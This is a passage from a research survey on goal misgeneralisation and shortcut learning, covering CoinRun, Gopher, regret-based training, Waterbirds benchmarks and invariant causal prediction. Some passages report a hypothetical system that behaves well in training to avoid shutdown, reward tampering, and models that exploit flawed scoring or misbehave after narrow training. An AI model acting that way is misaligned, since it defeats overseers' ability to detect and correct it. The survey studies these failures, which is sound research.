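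The third example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j + o − 6*. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for each value before answering. Gopher behaved correctly with one unknown or three. When there were no unknowns, as in "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after being told. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

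### The comparison with shortcut learning

| | Shortcut in a classifier | Misgeneralised goal in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the cue controls | The answer to one input | The outcome that the agent works towards over many steps |
| Does skill survive the shift? | It may or may not | Yes, by definition |
| How the failure looks | Wrong answers, mostly in conflict cases | Fluent behaviour with the wrong result |
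| Where the shift comes from | Usually from outside | From outside or from the agent's own actions |
| Possible harm | Depends on what people do with the answer | Depends on what the agent is able to do |

An example without neural networks makes the first row more concrete. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight the score

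a · cost + b · stops + c · night

where "night" is 1 for a flight at night and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. The customer dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. On two past occasions she took a non-stop night flight because the alternatives had a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices just as well, but they favour expensive flights at night. Now suppose the assistant can choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 9. The customer's own weights give −4 and −12, so she would fly by day. The learned weights give 4 and 11, and the assistant books the night flight.

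The assistant reads every flight's price and time correctly, but its scores reverse the customer's preferences. Giving it more flights to choose from makes its choice worse, because it searches for the most expensive night flight. A classifier that relies on a bad cue only labels each input correctly or incorrectly, without searching among options.

An agent can also cause the shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent gains a point for every tree it chops, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one left, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that the number of trees hardly fell, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilful, it cleared the trees from nearly all its worlds and scored almost nothing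 for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. A dog classifier's answers, by contrast, do not usually change which dogs people photograph next.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one, since it can use its skills to reach very bad states. The agent with the coloured spheres supports this, because it received a large negative total reward by following the wrong bot, when standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. But the comparison depends on the task. An incompetent controller of a chemical plant could cause a disaster without pursuing any goal, and a classifier can do great harm if doctors act on its answers, as the pneumonia model could have done to patients with asthma.

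Shah and colleagues also describe hypothetical cases with much higher stakes. In one, a system has an undesired goal and knows that its developers would shut it down for pursuing that goal. During training it would behave just like a well-intentioned system, so its scores would not reveal the difference. The worry is coherent, but their experiments provide little evidence of how likely it is. As they say, they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice.

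### Is it only shortcut learning in an agent?

Someone might argue that the new name adds nothing:

1. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the usual tests and fails under a shift that the designer cares about.
2. A policy with a misgeneralised goal is a rule of this kind.
3. Shortcuts and misgeneralised goals arise in the same way. Two cues agree in training, and the network learns the easier one.
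4. A policy only maps observations to actions, so saying that it has a goal adds nothing to a description of the rule.

Goal misgeneralisation would then simply be what we call shortcut learning when the system happens to be an agent.

Premise 1 is Geirhos and colleagues' definition. The CoinRun agents satisfy premise 2 because they did well on new levels like those in training and failed when the coin moved. The appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* also extends the idea in the other direction, where a classifier that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the picture can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting snow. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes the two phenomena as similar but distinguishes a shortcut *reward function* from a shortcut policy.

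Premise 3 is right about CoinRun. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn, much as networks prefer simple cues in images. But Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might also learn a proxy because it can be *denser* than the real goal, meaning that the agent reaches it more often. For example, an agent picks up keys earlier and more often than it opens chests. Ordinary classification has nothing quite like this, because every training example comes with its label.

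The keys are also a problem for premise 3 if "cue" means something that merely accompanies success, because a key is a means to the reward. With k keys and c chests in a maze, the most chests an agent can open is the smaller of k and c. With 3 keys and 10 chests, adding a key lets the agent open one more chest, so an intervention on the keys changes the reward. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an extra key would not change the reward. The agent acquired a wrong goal from a causal relation that held in training and stopped holding once keys were plentiful.

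This resembles exposure and infection after a vaccination campaign. The shields follow the same pattern, since they prevent losses only while there are monsters. Checking for causation would therefore not have warned the designers about either cue. Looking for the *direct* cause of the reward would help more. In the chain key → opened chest → reward, keys make no further difference once we know how many chests the agent has opened.

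Defenders of the argument can reply that Geirhos and colleagues' definition allows a shortcut to be causal. "Collect all the keys" passes the usual test and fails under a relevant shift, so it is a shortcut whatever produced it. This reply works, but defenders who use it must give up the claim that the cause is always an incidental correlation. The reply also doesn't address premise 4, which depends on when behaviour gives us reason to ascribe a goal.

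### When behaviour justifies ascribing a goal

Any behaviour achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so attributing a goal to a system is informative only if it helps predict the system's behaviour in situations other than the ones used to infer the goal. Shah and colleagues' approach is inspired by the *intentional stance*, a strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. They chose examples in which the system achieves a near-optimal score on some "non-trivial task", but they do not specify which tasks count as non-trivial.

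Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions observed in the new environment. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over goals R of P(τ | R) · P(R)

p_device(τ) = the sum over fixed policies d of P(τ | d) · P(d)

One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of a policy's behaviour. The first is calculated on the assumption that the behaviour aims at some goal, and the second on the assumption that it comes from a rule with no goal. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

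Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a small maze. One policy went to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and the test gave it a probability of 0.07. The test therefore separated the two kinds of failure, but the possible goals in this maze were simply its squares. The researchers acknowledge that for most environments it is hard to say which goals are possible and how likely each is, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

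Even without such a calculation, researchers can create situations in which the candidate goals predict different behaviour, as the permeable wall did for "move right" and "reach the wall". We also have reason to speak of a goal when an agent gets past unfamiliar obstacles and still arrives at the same kind of place, because no fixed sequence of movements would produce that result. Premise 4 is therefore wrong about the CoinRun agents. "It is trying to get to the right" predicts what they do on new levels and is much shorter than a description of the network.

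The premise is closer to the truth for Gopher. In all ten worked examples, the computer's first reply was a question. A rule such as "begin with a question" predicts Gopher's behaviour as well as a goal does, and the experiment did not test whether Gopher would find another way to ask its question if the first way were blocked. We have even less reason to attribute a goal to a classifier that responds to snow, because it takes no steps towards anything.

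Even when an agent clearly pursues a goal, whether that goal is wrong depends on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but correct generalisation if they wanted it to find yellow things.

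The argument is therefore right about much of how misgeneralised goals arise, and the remedies can overlap too. But an agent that keeps its skills and works towards the wrong outcome needs a separate check, because it would pass a test of whether it can still do the task.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated when a few conflict cases are enough, as the 2% of levels with a moved coin were in CoinRun. In their terms, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a given amount C. A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment.

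Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its average return, where the return is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds a policy within ε of the best possible average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may end with this policy. Its loss in deployment can then be more than β · C.

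Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in training mazes, 99% of which have the cheese in the top left corner. If each success counts as 1, a mouse that always goes to that corner has an average return of about 0.99. If only 10% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese there, its average return drops to 0.10.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case *regret* instead. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the policy achieves:

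regret(π, level) = best return on the level − return of π on the level

An adversary chooses the levels where the regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would choose such mazes until the mouse changed its behaviour.

To prove that this works, assume the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. Maximising the worst-case return would not give this guarantee, because an adversary could choose mazes with no solution, where the mouse can learn nothing.

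The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training in some runs, and none or all of it in others. In the first world, the cheese usually lies in the corner, and in the second, it usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

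Agents given ordinary training misgeneralised unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not hold for every task. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1% in the corner task, and some succeeded with even less.

One method only stores and replays levels it has already encountered, so it can't find distinguishing levels that never come up. A second method also edits the stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original training set.

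The other problem is that the best possible return is usually unknown. The standard estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. In keys and chests, agents rarely got a high return by chance on distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low and these levels seemed to offer little to learn. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the exact best return, the method did well at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested.

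All this assumes that designers can generate conflict cases and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maze with cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that in less artificial tasks, designers may never have worked out the right reward for the unusual situations that separate a proxy from the real goal.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

Developers often train a system in several stages, and a goal learned in one stage may persist after the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes. Each maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross or a black ring, and the agent gained a point for reaching it and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. Of 108 agents, some trained with one goal object and others with two in succession,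 for three million steps each. Another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze for at least part of their training.

Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 kinds of environment, one for each pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first. Training had not constrained these choices, so the agents might have behaved erratically.

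They mostly did not. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the 276 pairs to give each of the 24 objects a score, like a chess rating. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

This coherence is good evidence of stable preferences, but it does not by itself show that the agents have goals in a sense that classifiers lack, since the feature strengths of text cues, described earlier, form a similar scale. "Goal" is the better word here because the agents navigated new mazes to reach the objects they favoured.

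Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Brown and Young fitted a model in which each pair of features has a similarity s, estimated from the agents' behaviour. If training begins with no preferences and continues until it has fully converged on object A, the value of another object B is approximately

value of B = value of A × s(A, B) / s(A, A)

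where s(A, B) adds up the similarities between each feature of A and each feature of B. For a red cross, their estimates give s(A, A) = 12.57. The sum is 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.10 for a red ring. After training on red crosses, an agent should therefore value a blue cross about 63% as much as the original goal, and a red ring about 25% as much.

Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the two objects had no feature in common. This is probably because the first object was absent from the second stage, so training never penalised a continued preference for it. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more but learned less about the new feature than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

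The model predicted an agent's preferred object in 87.71% of cases from the agent's training history alone. A version given only the last stage of training was right in 77.28% of cases, so the first stage mattered too. The order of the stages mattered much less overall, since a version that treated them as simultaneous was right in 87.10% of cases. However, reversing the order could change an agent's preferences significantly when the two goals shared a feature.

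Each agent had only one random seed, and all of them used the same type of network, training algorithm and maze. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects the type of network. The more general result, that a later stage of training doesn't erase an earlier goal that it never tests, may apply to language models, since developers train them in several stages too. Brown and Young mention this as their motivation, but they did not test any language models.

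### Disputed cases in language models

Behaviour that looks like goal misgeneralisation in a language model is hard to classify, because it is rarely clear what the training feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The model may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then applied this goal to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they might have preferred such an answer.

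The advice is a case of goal misgeneralisation if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would not have, the feedback itself was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case remains unclear.

More recent findings raise the same difficulty. Brown and Young cite work by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, in which training on a narrow task made language models misbehave much more broadly. They also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. These results may not count as goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues reserve the term for systems that received correct feedback, and training that rewarded the exploits would have given incorrect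 feedback. Researchers would also need further tests to establish whether such a model pursues one goal across situations or has picked up a loose collection of bad habits.

Researchers also classify *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that determines its reward, in different ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says one can regard it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the system has learned to seek the reward signal instead of the task. Langosco and colleagues' criterion for misgeneralisation requires a low score on the training reward, but a system that tampers successfully records a high one. Whether tampering meets the criterion depends on whether "reward" means the number the system receives or the number the designers' rule would have given without tampering.

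## Testing a cue by changing it

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed which goal the agents had learned, because the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. Researchers can test other cues similarly, by altering the cue or breaking its link with the target. Such tests can show whether the model relies on the cue and whether the cue influences the target, two questions that people often confuse.

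Suppose a program forecasts storms from a barometer reading. Changing the reading in the program's input file changes the forecast, so the program relies on the reading, even though the reading does not influence storms. A model's predictions can also depend very little on a real cause. In the earlier example of daily walks, if a model were trained after doctors had prescribed walks to frail patients, its predictions of heart attacks would barely depend on walking.

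| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester observes | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict cases | The mix of inputs | The model's accuracy in each group | Does the model rely on the cue? |
| Counterfactual edit | One attribute of an input | The model's output | Does the model rely on the cue? |
| Experiment on the world | The cue itself | The target | Does the cue influence the target? |

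### Conflict cases and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used set of conflict cases called Waterbirds. The images combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and the model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating extra training images, lists the size of each group, defined by bird type and background.

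| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. A model that uses only the background would therefore score 95% on new images with the same mix, getting every matching image right and every conflict case wrong. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, would be 0%. Average accuracy can hide even a complete failure on one group. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would average 98.8%.

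The test set has equal numbers of matching and conflicting images, but researchers usually report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set. With this weighting, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks averaged 97.3% accuracy, with 60.0% on the worst group. When the researchers stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to what a classifier that used only the background would score.

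They tried to fix this with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of E[loss | group g]

This objective alone wasn't enough, because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with standard settings and 86.0% with early stopping.

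Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a remedy that takes much less compute. They trained a network on Waterbirds as usual, then discarded its last layer, which computes weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers extract. They then trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. This *last-layer retraining* raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered weighted average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

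To see why it works, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested them on both the usual images and images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a conflict case could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. This qualifies the earlier findings on simplicity bias, in which networks seemed to make no use of complicated features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture. Some networks got every conflict case in the worst group wrong, yet a new last layer could usually identify the harder picture from their features.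 This mainly failed when the correlation was perfect and the picture was much harder, a photograph of a car or truck.

The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of their ability to recognise birds. Last-layer retraining is also less reliable on some other datasets. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that it could improve performance on the worst group in medical data but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations.

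More recent results show how much the method depends on conflict cases. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained networks on the full Waterbirds set and again without its 240 conflict images.

| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, no conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
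| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

The last figure is consistent with the experiment with grey backgrounds, because the early layers can learn to recognise birds without conflict cases, but the new last layer needs some to learn which features to use.

Roder and Schweighofer's method creates the missing conflict cases. A second network, trained on 287 images with the bird marked, separates each bird from its background, and the method then pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. It reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group when the original data had no conflict cases. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% in this setting, using a different method based on models that link images and text.

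Large general-purpose models do not automatically solve the problem. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group and Qwen3-VL scored 70.6%, even though Roder and Schweighofer had prompted Qwen3-VL to ignore the background. But CLIP averaged only 60.0% across the test images, so it may simply be poor at telling these birds apart.

Worst-group accuracy depends on how hard the group's images are to classify, as well as on how much the network relies on the cue. In the experiment with grey backgrounds, the network trained with no correlation between background and label still got 8% of its worst group wrong on the usual images. We would therefore expect a similar network to score in the low nineties even if it never had a reason to use the background.

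### Groups that are small, mislabelled or unknown

Someone has to decide which groups to compare and label their members. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods use group labels to choose settings, even if not in training. The choice of settings is unreliable when a group is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results to validation sets with only two images per minority group, where accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

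Wrong labels can also fill a small group with false conflict cases. If 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A method that emphasised this group would mostly be learning from mistakes. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% when 10% of them were flipped, and to 52.2% at 30%. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled conflict cases, still reached 85.3% at 30%.

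A model can also fail on a group that nobody has defined. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, found that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in the data. The group of waterbirds on land, for instance, includes several species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group and found that most existing methods did notably worse. A high worst-group score is therefore evidence about the groups as they were defined and composed in the test.

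### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that different benchmarks often favour different methods, which suggests that worst-group accuracy doesn't measure a general ability to ignore bad cues. In published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods. The best method can also change on a single benchmark. In their own runs, a method that blends pairs of training images came first on Waterbirds.

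Bell and colleagues propose that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure how similar two problems are, they compare an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

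K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)]

A large K means that a model does much better on the worst group when training discourages it from using the cue. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, the celebrity photographs. For NICO++ it is −0.47, so the spurious correlation is probably not what makes that benchmark hard. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three conditions. Models trained in the ordinary way did about equally well on all its groups, so there was no gap for a remedy to fix.

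This explains some of the disagreement and suggests choosing a method by computing K for the new data and using whichever method works best on the benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as picking the method with the best average score across benchmarks. But its advantage over the better of two such averages was never more than about 1.1 percentage points, and on MetaShift it scored 72.3%, while choosing by an average would have given 80.0%. Computing K also requires group labels.

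The rankings of methods still differ between datasets in the comparison by Jo and colleagues. Among methods that use group labels only for validation, AFR came third of seven on Waterbirds with 90.4%, within half a point of the leader. On coloured digits, it came last of the six tested, with 53.5% against 72.5% for the leader. A quarter of the labels in the digit data are deliberately wrong, and AFR gives more weight to examples with a high loss, which include mislabelled ones. The choice of method should therefore depend on what else is wrong with the data, as well as on whether they contain a spurious correlation.

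### Counterfactual edits

Groups of different birds may differ in more than their backgrounds, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Putting the same bird on two backgrounds avoids this problem. In a *counterfactual edit* like this, a tester changes one attribute of an input, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the model's output changes. For example, a tester might replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and check whether the model predicts a less positive opinion of the meal. The test needs no labelled groups, and it can reveal reliance on a cue in a single case.

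Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means to pass all such tests. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except possibly on inputs that have probability zero.

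Ordinary data usually contain only one version of a text, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out which statistical pattern an invariant model must produce. The pattern depends on how the data arise.

| Causal structure | Example | Pattern for an invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| The target influences the text | A film's rating shapes its review, and Z is the genre | Output independent of genre among reviews with the same rating |
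| The text influences the target, and a common cause links Z with the target | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, Z is its sentiment, and the type of product affects both | Output independent of sentiment overall |
| The text influences the target, and selection links Z with the target | The same votes, in a sample chosen by sentiment and votes | Output independent of sentiment among reviews with the same votes |

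The third pattern also requires that Z and the part of the text Z does not affect together contain all the text's information about the target.

Suppose that 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films have good ratings, and that the data contain equal numbers of each. A perfect predictor labels 80% of the comedies and 40% of the horror films good, so its output correlates with genre even if it never uses genre as a cue. The correlation disappears among films with the same rating. If a developer wrongly required the output to be independent of genre across all films, the model would have to label the same share of both genres good, and at least 20% of its predictions would be wrong.

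Helpful votes can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose readers vote for well-written reviews and for reviews of books, and book reviews tend to be positive. Among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to be about a book, so it probably got its votes for good writing. A model that judges only the writing will therefore tend to score negative reviews higher within this group. The number of votes is a collider, like the burglar alarm, and requiring the model's scores to be independent of whether a review is positive or negative, among reviews with the same number of votes, would push the model away from judging the writing alone.

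Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT with a penalty for violating one pattern or the other. In one experiment, the model predicted ratings from reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. The rating influences the text, so the first pattern in the table applies. When they penalised violations of that pattern, the share of answers that changed with the signal fell to 1.4%. With the other penalty, it fell to 2.8% at best, and the model became much less accurate. With real product reviews and a target that influences the text, the other penalty made the model *more* sensitive to edits that swapped positive and negative adjectives.

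A model can show the right pattern without being invariant. It could change its answer every time the genre changed, as long as the changes in each direction balanced out. Invariance is also not always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model invariant to sentiment would have to ignore this extra detail, even if it helped predict the votes everywhere.

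### Edits that change too much

The definition assumes an edit that changes only Z and whatever Z influences. Srivastava and colleagues, who used rewritten answers to train the reward model Crome, acknowledge that making such an edit to a text is intractable and that a language model can only approximate it.

*RATE* (2024) deals with this problem by rewriting a text twice. Suppose that a reward model gives a cheerful answer 2.0 points. A language model rewrites the answer in a gloomy tone but also corrects some typos, and the score falls to 1.5. The cheerful tone seems to add 0.5 points. A second rewrite restores the tone but leaves the typos corrected, and the score rises to 2.5. Comparing the two rewrites shows that the tone adds 1.0 points. This works to the extent that both rewrites contain the same unintended changes, which is not guaranteed.

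Removing a cue can also mislead. Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the digit in images that joined a digit to a harder picture, to see whether the network could use the picture alone. The digit was a 0 or a 1, and they point out that a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty space as weak evidence of a 1. A wrong answer might then come from the blank space rather than from an inability to recognise the picture.

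An edit also tests only the attribute someone thought to change. Moving the metal token in a chest X-ray would have shown that the pneumonia networks relied on it, but a tester would first have had to suspect the token. If the output does not change, the model may still rely on another cue, or on the same cue in other inputs.

### Experiments on the world

Veitch and colleagues distinguish a change's effect on a model's prediction from its effect on the true label. Editing a review's sentiment and giving both versions to a model tests only the effect on the prediction. To test whether sentiment influences helpful votes, a website could show each version to randomly chosen readers and count the votes. Both tests can use the same pair of texts, but their results may differ if the model responds to sentiment and readers do not.

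Random assignment disconnects the cue from its usual causes. If a coin toss decided who took the daily walks, walkers and non-walkers would include the same share of frail people on average. Then 12.5% of walkers would have heart attacks, compared with 25% of non-walkers, and the benefit of walking would be visible.

Such an experiment is possible only if someone can set the cue safely and ethically and has enough time to observe the target. Like an edit, the intervention can change more than the cue. In the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, the investigators randomised the drugs, not the heartbeats, so they could not separate the effect of suppressing the extra beats from the drugs' other effects. The result may also depend on where the experiment takes place and how the experimenter changes the cue.

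If changing the cue leaves the target unchanged, the cue may still be useful for prediction, as a fever is for infection and a barometer is for weather. The target may also affect the cue. To test whether an infection affects fever, an experimenter would have to change the infection and measure the fever.

Experiments are often impossible, since nobody can assign people an age or give a region a different climate. Researchers can instead look for hospitals, years or countries where the circumstances already differ, and check whether the relation between cue and target is the same in all of them.

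## Testing a cue by comparing environments

A relation between a cue and its target is more likely to be causal if it stays the same across hospitals with different patients, equipment and practices. A correlation that comes from a common cause depends on several mechanisms, and a change in any of them can alter it. The relation between a target and all its direct causes depends only on the mechanism that produces the target, so changes to other mechanisms don't affect it.

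The Epicurean Bromius similarly recommended examining many varied cases. This requires keeping the environments separate, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers commonly shuffle them together. For example, the creators of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. This destroyed the information about which features vary from writer to writer.

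### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a statistical procedure from this idea. It needs data on a target Y and some features from at least two environments. The researcher doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, but must assume that the mechanism producing Y does not. The procedure has three steps:

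1. For every set S of features, including the empty set, state the null hypothesis that Y depends on the features in S in the same way everywhere. In the linear version, this means that Y = μ + β·X_S + ε, where the intercept μ, the coefficients β and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the features in S.
2. Test each hypothesis at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%. A fast method fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
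3. Keep only the features that belong to every set whose hypothesis survived.

Without the linearity assumption, the hypothesis is that P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment. This is the condition for stable prediction in a selection diagram, but here researchers test it on data instead of deriving it from a graph.

Suppose X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise, X₂ is Y plus more noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. The environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B.

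| Set of features | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Error variance in A and B | Does the hypothesis survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.83 X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

With enough data, the tests would reject the first and third hypotheses. The last one survives even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because Y produces X₂ in the same way in both environments. Only X₁ belongs to both surviving sets, so the procedure correctly returns X₁.

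If S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ is the set that the procedure returns, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

so at a 5% level, the answer contains a feature that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time. The proof is short. The hypothesis for S* is true, so the test rejects it with a probability of at most α. If the test does not reject it, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. Testing thousands of other sets does no harm, because each additional survivor can only make the answer smaller.

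Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of dataset, and the procedure's error rate stayed within its 5% limit in all of them. Every other method they tried had an error rate of at least 40% in some cases. But the procedure was best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 of the 100 cases, while another method, which uses non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) observes that the data at hand rarely show whether a causal discovery is right. Peters and colleagues could check their predictions because they had measurements of 6,170 yeast genes from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They left out the strains that would have revealed the answers, used the procedure to predict which genes influence which others, and then checked the predictions against the omitted strains. Six of the eight predictions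 were right, whereas random guesses would be right about 9% of the time. When they relaxed the requirement for model fit, 9 of 21 were right. This is good evidence that the procedure finds real causes, but the number of predictions is small and the success rate depends on the settings.

### Why the answer is often the empty set

The procedure is cautious, and often its answer contains no features at all. This can happen in several ways.

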